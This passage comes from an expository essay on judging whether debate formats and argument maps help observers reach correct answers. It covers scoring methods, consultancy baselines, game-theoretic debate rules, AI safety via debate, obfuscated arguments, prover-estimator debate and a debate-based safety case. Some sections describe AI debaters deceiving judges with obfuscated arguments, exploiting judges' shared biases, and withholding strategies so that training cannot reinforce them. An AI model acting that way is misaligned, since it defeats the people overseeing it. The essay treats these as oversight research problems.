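Suppose an observer is 90% confident on 50 questions and gets 40 right, and is 60% confident on another 50 and gets 30 right. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the calibration error is 5 points.

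An observer can be well calibrated without knowing which claims are true. If half the claims are true, an observer who always says 50% has no calibration error. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, so it is a better overall measure but a poor measure of calibration alone. Rahman and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser, and they treat the difference as evidence that debate improved calibration. But the debate group was also right more often, which would lower the score even if calibration had stayed the same.

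### Two tools and one true claim

The Brier score measures how much each tool in the earlier example helped or harmed the observers. In this version the claim is still true, but the debaters end at slightly different figures.

| | Before | After tool A | After tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 90% and 10% | 30% and 30% | 88% and 12% |
| Gap between debaters | 80 points | 0 points | 76 points |
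| Observers | 50% | 35% | 75% |
| Observers' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.4225 | 0.0625 |

Tool A gets the best possible score for agreement even though it makes observers less accurate. Tool B cuts its observers' Brier score (lower is better) by three quarters while barely changing the debaters' views.

One claim isn't enough to recommend tool B, though, because the tool might lead observers to say 75% on every claim, true or false. Saying 75% gives a Brier score of 0.0625 on a true claim and 0.5625 on a false one. The average is 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Experimenters therefore need a mixture of true and false claims, or pairs of answers in which either one could be right.

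### What each comparison isolates

An improvement in observers' judgments could come from the tool's structure, the information it contains, or extra time spent thinking. Experimenters separate these causes by choosing what the comparison group gets.

When the comparison group gets no help, the difference in accuracy combines the effect of the debate format with the effect of any information the debate contains. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story questions, with AI models as debaters. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, against 88% for those who read a debate. But almost any honest text about a story would help people who can't read the story itself, so this comparison can't show that the debate format caused the improvement.

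A plain text of equal length is a stricter comparison. To test an argument map, an experimenter could give one group the map and another group the same claims and evidence in ordinary paragraphs. If the map's readers judge better, the layout must be the cause. AI debates are harder to match this way because the arguments differ between conditions. Khan and colleagues at least matched the length, limiting every transcript to 900 words over three rounds. Each round allowed 150 words for each of two debaters, or 300 for a lone adviser. However, an adviser can fill 300 words with repetition, so equal length doesn't guarantee equal information.

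Research on AI debate usually compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a lone adviser, the consultant. The consultant has to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a judge who believes every consultant is right 50% of the time, as often as by tossing a coin. The comparison isolates the value of having an opponent. Michael and colleagues also meant consultancy as a worst case of a common way to train AI models, in which people rate the models' answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the models learn to sound right.

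When debate beats consultancy, the reason could be that the judge hears both sides or that the two sides answer each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separated these explanations with two more comparisons, using an AI judge. Accuracy was 68% in ordinary consultancy and 72% when the judge rated a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the ratings. It was 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's, and 77% in a full debate, where each side could reply to the other.

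Most of debate's nine-point advantage over consultancy thus came from hearing two advocates, and at most two points came from rebuttal. Even those two points may have come from better opening arguments, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters to win debates and the consultants to persuade alone.

The accuracy of judges who can see all the evidence provides a ceiling for measuring how much a debate helps. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judges were right 48% of the time with no help, 76% after a debate and 92.5% when they could read the story. Debate therefore closed about three-fifths of the gap between judging with no help and judging with the story. This calculation only makes sense if the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also uses mathematics and logic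 problems that the judge can see in full. On those problems, a judge with no help already has all the evidence, so a debate can only help it reason better.

If the observer knows which answer an AI prefers, the experimenter should also compare the observer's accuracy with the score from always copying the AI. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time, and chose questions so that it was right on three out of four. After questioning the model, participants were right 71% of the time, which was far better than their first guesses, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its answers.

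### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but warned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant often has to defend a wrong answer. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the finding shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

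One proposed replacement lets the AI choose which answer to defend. Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that this method is usually stronger, provided that developers have trained the AI to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, such an AI will choose the truth, even if it would rather deceive the judge. Ordinary consultancy loses this advantage by assigning the answer at random. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore used open consultancy as their main comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but they did not train the AI to be convincing.

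A researcher who had used the random version defended it in a comment on Roger's post. If an AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time, the judge can score 90% by always agreeing with it. Random assignment removes that shortcut, so a judge who does better than 50% must have learned something from the conversation. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is useful for finding out how debate works, but still preferred the open version for deciding whether debate is the best way to use an untrusted AI.

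Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case of the agreeable judge, a procedure called OpenTrust in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On school mathematics problems, one of their AI models chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who followed OpenTrust would be right just as often. But the procedure includes no oversight, so if the AI started to lie, the judge would still believe it.

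They propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying. The experimenters run the procedure twice on each question, once with the AI defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. Then

agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

where p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. If a truthful AI persuades the judge to 80% and a lying one to 60%, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer the truth.

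In consultancy, the two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. But in a debate where both sides speak at once, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenters are scoring. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the agent score difference becomes another measure of how strongly the judge favours the truth. In consultancy the two measures can give different results, which is why Sudhir and colleagues think earlier experiments compared the wrong numbers.

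In their own small experiment, on 100 school mathematics problems, they used a version based on Brier scores, because a logarithm becomes infinite when a judge gives an answer zero probability. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3, but a judge who ignored the AI scored 1.2. Debate was therefore much better than consultancy but only slightly better than no help, much as the critics of consultancy would expect.

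The measure has weaknesses. The logarithmic version depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a judge who gives 8% to a truthful AI and 6% to a lying one gets the same 0.29 as the judge above, despite rejecting nearly everything the truthful AI says. The researchers also have to instruct a model to lie, and it may lie less skilfully than a model that does so without being told to. Most importantly, the measure was designed for training AI models. For a council member reading an argument map, it matters more whether the final judgment is right.

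### How a guesser can win

Accuracy is also misleading when correct and incorrect answers are unequal in number. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one AI proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. If 74% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every one is 74% accurate but never catches a mistake.

The F1 score is a common remedy. To score a judge on spotting wrong answers, one first needs two quantities. Precision is the share of the answers the judge calls wrong that really are wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong answers that the judge catches. Then

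F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Elasky and colleagues calculated one F1 score for spotting wrong answers and another for recognising right ones, then averaged the two to get macro-F1. A judge who accepts every answer gets 0 on the first score because they spot no wrong answers.

But F1 also depends on how often a judge says "wrong", even if the judge is only guessing. Suppose half the answers are correct and two people guess at random. The first says "correct" 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Both are 50% accurate, and both have a precision of 0.5, because half of the answers they call wrong are wrong. The first identifies 10% of the wrong answers, so the F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. The second identifies 50% and gets 0.5. Averaging in the F1 for right answers narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the first guesser's macro-F1 is about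 0.40 and the second's is still 0.5.

This matters because a judge who hears only one side tends to agree with it, like the first guesser. Some of debate's advantage in macro-F1 could therefore come from making judges less agreeable without making them better informed. The separate error rates are stronger evidence that debate informs judges. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right answers as before. A judge who only became more willing to say "wrong" would have rejected more of both.

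### Who counts as neutral

Neutral observers can still have a reason to be right. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and ranked them by average score, so a judge wanted to find the correct answer but didn't care which debater argued for it.

Neutrality can also mean having no prior view. Invented stories are useful because judges are unlikely to have opinions about them already, and in 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Recchia and colleagues add that an ideal judge wouldn't know which answer the AI under test prefers, since people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already expect. But few people have no view on public controversies, and they may be unlike the people who would use the tool. Even if debates help judges with no prior view answer questions about a science-fiction story, that doesn't show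 a debate can help someone who has had opinions about nuclear power for twenty years.

The alternative is to recruit equal numbers of people with opposing views, but this doesn't ensure that half the panel starts with the wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 candidates to find 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start of the debate sessions, at 64% and 62%. Someone who believes in masks can still be wrong about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

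Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the question. For instance, a participant who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed would be more likely to accept a false claim about American policy towards them. About half the participants held the correct general belief on their topic, and half held the mistaken one. Even so, only 41.3% of first judgments in the main debate group were right, compared with 51.3% in the consultancy group. The debate group's accuracy then rose 16.3 points to 57.6%, but random guessing alone would have raised it to 50%.

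Balanced panels create a similar problem for the Brier score. Suppose that half the observers of a true claim start at 90% and half at 10%, so their average score is 0.41. A tool that only shakes everyone's confidence might move them all to 50%, which would improve the score to 0.25. Dropping unjustified certainty has some value, but the panel's average probability for the true claim stayed at 50%. An experimenter can detect this by reporting that average alongside the Brier score, and by showing separate results for observers who started out right and those who started out wrong.

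## Debate rules designed to inform a listener

Accuracy scores compare debate tools after people have used them, but a designer would also like to know in advance which rules will help a listener most. Economists and computer scientists have studied this by modelling a debate as a game between players who want only to win. The players never need to agree. The designer looks for the rules that make the listener most likely to be right when the players are trying to win.

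### Five aspects and time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe a listener who must choose between two options, such as keeping a power plant open or closing it. Five aspects matter equally, say safety, cost, emissions, jobs and reliability. Each favours one option, and the right choice is the one that at least three of them favour. The listener doesn't know which option each aspect favours. Two debaters do know, but each wants their own option chosen whatever the facts. A debater can prove that an aspect favours their side but can't lie, and never mentions an aspect that favours the opponent.

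If there were time for three arguments, the listener would need only one debater and could avoid all mistakes by choosing that debater's option only if the debater proved that three aspects favour it. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore allow only two arguments in total and look for the best way to use them.

If each aspect is equally likely to favour either option, as Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, later assumed, there are 32 equally likely cases. A listener who hears nothing is wrong half the time. The best rule for each format does much better:

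| Format | Mistakes in 32 cases | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 | 15.6% |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies | 3 | 9.4% |

When only one debater speaks, a listener who accepts any two arguments makes 10 mistakes, one for every case in which exactly two aspects favour the speaker. A better rule requires two arguments from the same group, where aspects 1, 2 and 3 form one group and aspects 4 and 5 form the other. Any speaker favoured by at least three aspects has two in the same group, so a speaker who deserves to win always can. The listener now makes only four mistakes, in the cases where exactly two aspects favour the speaker and both are in the same group.

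In the simultaneous format, neither debater can respond to the other. Under the best rule, the outcome in ten of the cases depends on guessing what the opponent will say. Each side wins those cases half the time, so the rule produces five mistakes on average.

The reply format does best, with this rule:

| First debater's argument | Replies that win for the second debater |
|---|---|
| Aspect 1 | Only aspect 2 |
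| Aspect 2 | Aspect 3 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 3 | Only aspect 4 |
| Aspect 4 | Aspect 2 or aspect 5 |
| Aspect 5 | Aspect 1 or aspect 4 |

The first debater wins by naming an aspect to which the opponent has no accepted reply. For example, a first debater with aspects 1 and 2 on their side opens with aspect 1, because the only accepted reply is aspect 2. The listener chooses wrongly in three cases, when the first debater wins with only aspects 1 and 2 or only aspects 3 and 4, and when the first debater loses with exactly aspects 1, 3 and 5. The listener chooses correctly in the other 29 cases.

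### Why the same argument can be a good or a bad reply

All five aspects matter equally, yet under this rule aspect 2 answers aspect 1 and aspect 3 doesn't. A listener who only counted arguments would almost always hear one for each side and learn very little. The listener can learn more from which argument a debater picks. If aspect 2 favoured the second debater, they would have used it to answer aspect 1, so replying with aspect 3 shows that aspect 2 favours the first debater. The listener knows that two aspects favour the first debater and one favours the second. The first debater has a majority unless both remaining aspects favour the second, so the first debater's option is right 75% of the time.

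The order of the arguments matters too. Aspects 1 and 3 each fail as a reply to the other, so the first speaker wins the exchange whichever of the two they raise. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule in their model includes a pair like this.

People seem to read replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, after an opponent had shown that it had declined in Bangkok. The students could reply with equally good evidence from one of four cities: Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. In another question, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer a report about Tuesday's television programmes with one about Wednesday's rather than Thursday's. These small surveys show which replies people find persuasive, but not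 whether listeners who think this way make better decisions.

A real audience would probably also struggle to use the table above. Glazer and Rubinstein tried a rule that people could state in ordinary words: a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the region. This rule leads to seven mistakes, or 22%. Requiring a single speaker to give two arguments from the same region leads to only four. In this model, hearing a reply therefore helps only if the listener interprets it well. A listener with a crude rule would do better to question just one side.

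Glazer and Rubinstein mention another format that never leads the listener to the wrong conclusion. The first debater makes claims about three aspects without proving any of them, and the second debater wins only by showing that one of the claims is false. Because the second debater knows which claims are false, the first debater wins exactly when all three are true, and the listener never has to check more than one. Their model excludes this format by requiring debaters to prove everything they say, but AI debate relies on the same division of labour, in which one side makes many claims and an informed opponent chooses which to test.

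### When competing advocates reveal the truth

A listener can sometimes learn the truth from a single self-interested advocate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider advocates who can withhold facts but can't lie, with no limit on how much they can reveal. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality rating, from 1 to 5, and can prove it. A sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the seller leaves out. Any seller with a 2 or higher will then show the rating, because silence would make the buyer assume a 1, so the buyer learns the true rating in every case. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have shown and which way the seller wants to push the decision. A buyer who infers nothing from silence will overpay for bad products.

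Adding a competitor doesn't always protect such a buyer. If two rival products have the same defect, both sellers may want to keep quiet about it. Competition leads even a naive listener to the right choice when the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the listener is about to choose wrongly, at least one advocate must prefer the right choice and be able to prove the facts that support it.

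Mill asked only that the bystander hear both sides. Milgrom and Roberts' conditions are stricter, and real disputes often fail to meet them. In Davis's example, a defence team finds evidence that would help the prosecution, but the prosecutors can't reveal it because they don't know it exists.

### The AI debate game

In AI research, debate is a proposed form of scalable oversight, the use of people or weaker AI models to supervise more capable AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave more true and useful information. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards the winner. Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

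In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full case for either place would cover beaches, prices, weather and much else, with replies to every point and replies to those replies. The debate follows only one path through this tree of arguments. A debater who abandons a point for a new one loses, so the judge only has to decide the last point.

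Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep inventing details that fit everything the judge could check, while the opponent only has to expose one detail that doesn't fit. They regard this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and not others.

A small version of one of their mathematical examples shows how a debate can reduce a large question to one simple check. Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and she has to split that half too.

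| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

Alice ends up claiming that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has checked four small sums and one number, without having to count the primes. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts must add up, so at every split at least one half is wrong. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have ended up disputing a true claim. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would need only 20 splits.

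### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to show how far this method could go in principle. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for what a computer can feasibly do.

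Alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an adviser supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku (on grids of any size) whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Now let Alice make a statement x and Bob give a reply y. Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts

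Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, the judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more. One question in PSPACE is who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

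The proof uses an older theorem that every PSPACE question can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for every" clauses. Alice chooses the statements for the "there is" clauses and Bob for the "for every" clauses. The debater with the right answer, Alice if it is yes and Bob if it is no, has a winning reply to anything the other says, and so always wins when both play optimally.

Irving and colleagues present this result as an analogy. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies a fixed rule perfectly, whereas people tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. Following one path is also awkward when a conclusion depends on many pieces of weak evidence, as in Alexander's lockdown example, because refuting one piece may hardly weaken the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point,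 so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple AI model, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge picked, the honest debater won on only 74.4%, so much of the difficulty of lying came from having to commit early.

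### Questions on which the truth can lose

Real debates often end before the debaters have made every relevant point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models a judge with limited patience. The answer to a question depends on certain features of the world, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates correctly on each feature but, unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's listener, doesn't ask why the debater chose to reveal it.

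Suppose each debater can give N arguments. If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the judge reaches the correct answer. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

Some questions are harder to argue from one side. Suppose an honest debater wants to show that a plant passed all ten of its safety checks. If the debater can reveal only one result at a time, that takes ten arguments, while the opponent just has to talk about something else. A rule letting the honest debater claim that the plant passed all ten and challenge the opponent to name a failure would fix this. Kovařík and Carey think such broad, refutable claims are probably critical to debate's success, though their simple model leaves them out.

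Other questions stay open until the debaters reveal the last fact. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features are present, any feature still hidden could reverse it. The judge may stay at 50% throughout, or swing from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other. A dishonest debater can also waste time by raising problems that look fatal but have a solution. The honest debater has to use a turn to explain each solution, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing them all.

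Debates about independent pieces of evidence are easier to analyse, because each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Both debaters should present their strongest evidence first, and the judge's error depends on the evidence they leave out. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. One side has two strong arguments that each multiply the odds in its favour by four, and the other has ten weaker arguments that each halve those odds. All twelve together give odds of 16 to 1,024, so the first side has a 1.5% chance of being right. But if each side has time for only two arguments, the odds are 16 to 4, and the judge ends up 80% confident in the wrong side.

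Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. This check misses some failures, such as the example with twelve arguments, where the judge would reach 80% whoever spoke first.

### Arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw

When Alice miscounted the primes, Bob could win because he knew the right count for each half. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which honest debaters lacked that kind of knowledge. People debated physics questions in front of human judges, and dishonest debaters could often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

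To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

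The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, though any given step is probably right. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. A judge who checks a few steps will probably find nothing wrong in either case.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Splitting the ranges again, as in the prime-counting debate, doesn't help. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found no such way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments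 from honest ones.

This doesn't contradict the PSPACE result, since debaters with unlimited computing power would always find the flaw. For debaters with ordinary limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the honest side to find any flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. That excludes much of what experts know, because an expert's long experience may justify 90% confidence in an answer even if the expert can't write out an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked each step.

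One response is the protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which gives a higher reward to the side with the right answer even when that side's computing time is limited. But that side has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

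### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep debates short without requiring the honest side to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a human can judge.

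In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is large. Bob loses whatever she gains. Before the last round, an error means an inconsistency among Bob's probabilities. For example, if he calls a claim unlikely and then gives high probabilities to all the parts that together establish it, Alice can gain from the mismatch.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob would have to guess where the flaw was and would usually lose. Here he can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and still reject the conclusion, because he is sure that one of the ten is wrong. Alice will probably pick a true claim, and his 90% will be off by only 10 points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error will shrink to about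 one point, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

This protects Bob from obfuscation, but it makes Alice's job harder when she is right, because Bob can resist a good argument by putting slightly low probabilities on many of its steps. The proof that an honest Alice will still win needs two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that could come up, and her argument must be stable, which means that

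chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance of error in any one step and ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 4%. But in a proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, if the errors never occurred together.

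If Alice can find only an unstable argument, she will tend to lose even when she is right. The method may therefore reject good arguments, but it shouldn't reward bad ones, because Bob's protection against them doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping this kind of debate for messier evidence.

The guarantee covers only average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be misled on a particular one. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the proof's upper limit on the extra power grows at least eightfold with each claim added to a step. With ten claims per step, this growth alone multiplies the limit by more than a billion. Each step can therefore contain only a few claims, which makes it harder to pool many studies at once. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists.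 Nobody could run its procedure for constructing him in practice, because it requires the right answers, so AI developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

### What a safety case based on debate still needs

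A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worked out what such an argument would require for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The developer would have to show that

- training has led the debaters to play close to optimally;
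- debaters who play this way give wrong answers only rarely;
- the error rate stays low once the system is in use;
- errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate for the second claim before its inventors published it. They have since supplied a proof, but only for stable arguments. UK AISI had no evidence that the relevant research questions have stable arguments, and left that part of the sketch blank.

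The first claim has a different gap. An AI might avoid trying some successful strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. Debate would then seem to have settled on its best strategies when it hadn't. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this but says nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

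The human judgments at the end of each debate also have to be good enough. Random mistakes should average out over a long training run, but shared biases won't, and the AI could learn to exploit them. In prover-estimator debate, a debater could also use a word differently in different claims, and a judge who sees only one claim would not notice.

The third and fourth claims limit where anyone could use the system. UK AISI proposes to keep training it during use, which corrects errors only after they happen. That is acceptable only where a few errors can't do much damage, so in UK AISI's sketch the AI runs in an isolated data centre and is reset regularly. UK AISI concluded that the overall argument wasn't strong with the techniques available in 2025. It also noted that most debate experiments had used the same set of reading-comprehension questions and simple formats in which debaters rarely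 broke claims into smaller ones, so they had hardly tested whether obfuscated or unstable arguments would be common in practice.

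## What argument maps do for their readers

People have drawn argument maps for almost two centuries, and researchers were running experiments on them well before anyone had two AI models debate each other. Most of these experiments measured students learning to draw maps, or teams using special software to write reports. Joyce's council member instead opens a finished map and has to decide who is right. The experiments closest to that situation mostly tested how much readers remember.

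### Recall and understanding

In *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013) gave 131 first-year students ten minutes to study 30 statements for and against the claim that computers can think. About half read the statements as prose. The others read a map of coloured boxes joined by arrows labelled with words such as "because" and "but". Some students worked in a lecture hall and others alone in a booth.

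The researchers then collected the material and gave two tests. In the recall test, students saw a statement followed by "Because" or "But" and had to fill in the missing reason or objection. In the comprehension test, they had to say whether each of twelve statements supported or opposed the main claim.

| | Map readers | Text readers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the lecture hall (out of 28) | 7.97 | 5.80 |
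| Recall in a booth (out of 28) | 6.18 | 4.29 |
| Comprehension in the lecture hall (out of 12) | 6.58 | 7.08 |
| Comprehension in a booth (out of 12) | 6.54 | 7.44 |

The map readers' lead in recall was too large to put down to chance, but the text readers' small lead in comprehension could have been chance. Guessing would give an average score of 6 out of 12, so neither group had much idea which side the statements were on.

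The recall test suited the map because its questions used the same kind of linking words as the arrows and asked for a box next to the one shown. The comprehension test asked how a box relates to the top of the map, which may be several links away. An objection to an objection, for instance, counts in favour of the main claim. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students who knew a test was coming memorised the statements at the expense of understanding the argument. The students also had to answer without the map, so the result doesn't show that maps fail to help people who can look at them, such as a council member who could keep the map open and trace the links.

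In a second experiment, 286 students had fifteen minutes to study arguments about whether aggression has a biological cause. With 30 statements, map readers scored 10.83 out of 24 for recall and text readers 7.76. With 50 statements, the scores were 6.47 and 5.26. When 199 of the students took the test again a week later, the map readers' lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant, with scores of 7.58 against 6.28 for the shorter argument and 4.05 against 3.94 for the longer one. The researchers had expected maps to help more with the longer argument, where prose is harder to follow, but found no sign of this. The Society Library's map of the Diablo Canyon debate has more than a hundred times as many entries as the longer argument.

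Remembering arguments is different from judging them. Suppose a map reader remembers six arguments that a power plant is dangerous and two that it is safe, while a text reader remembers only that the plant passed a thorough inspection last month. If the plant is safe, the text reader may well judge better. A layout that makes claims easier to remember also makes false claims easier to remember. Memory matters a lot to a juror who hears weeks of testimony, but less to someone with the document on their desk. Dwyer and colleagues didn't test whether students reached the right verdict about computers or aggression, and couldn't have, because neither question has a known answer.

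### What students learn by drawing maps

Tim van Gelder, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne who developed the mapping software Rationale, taught critical thinking by having students draw argument maps. To map a passage, a student must find its conclusion, separate the reasons for it, and supply any premises the writer left out. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020), a paper about a different reasoning tool, cites a 2007 meta-analysis of such courses by Alvarez Ortiz. At best, one semester of mapping raised critical-thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student from the mapping course would outscore about 73% of students from the others.

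Simon Cullen and colleagues reported a similar gain in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018). Undergraduates spent a twelve-week seminar mapping passages from philosophy papers and got individual feedback every week. Their scores on logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test rose by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. These questions have known answers, so the students became more accurate, at least on questions of this kind. But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, and those who took it may have been keener to improve.

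The courses also combine maps with teaching, practice and feedback. Dwyer (2011), in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, tried to separate their effects. One group took a six-week critical-thinking course that used maps, another took a course that used outlines, and a third took no course. Both courses improved inductive reasoning compared with no course. A later online course with maps raised overall critical-thinking scores, but its only comparison group took no course. In a memory experiment, students who turned a text into a map or an outline recalled more of it than students who wrote a summary. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sorting claims by what they support, which people can do in an indented list.

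None of this shows that an onlooker with a map would judge a dispute better. The students drew maps for weeks and then took a general test of reasoning, whereas an onlooker sees one finished map of an unfamiliar subject, perhaps for an hour. Students probably learn most from deciding where each claim belongs, which the reader of a finished map doesn't have to do. The courses might well produce better jurors and council members, but that would be a reason to train observers rather than give them maps.

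### Reasoning problems for intelligence analysts

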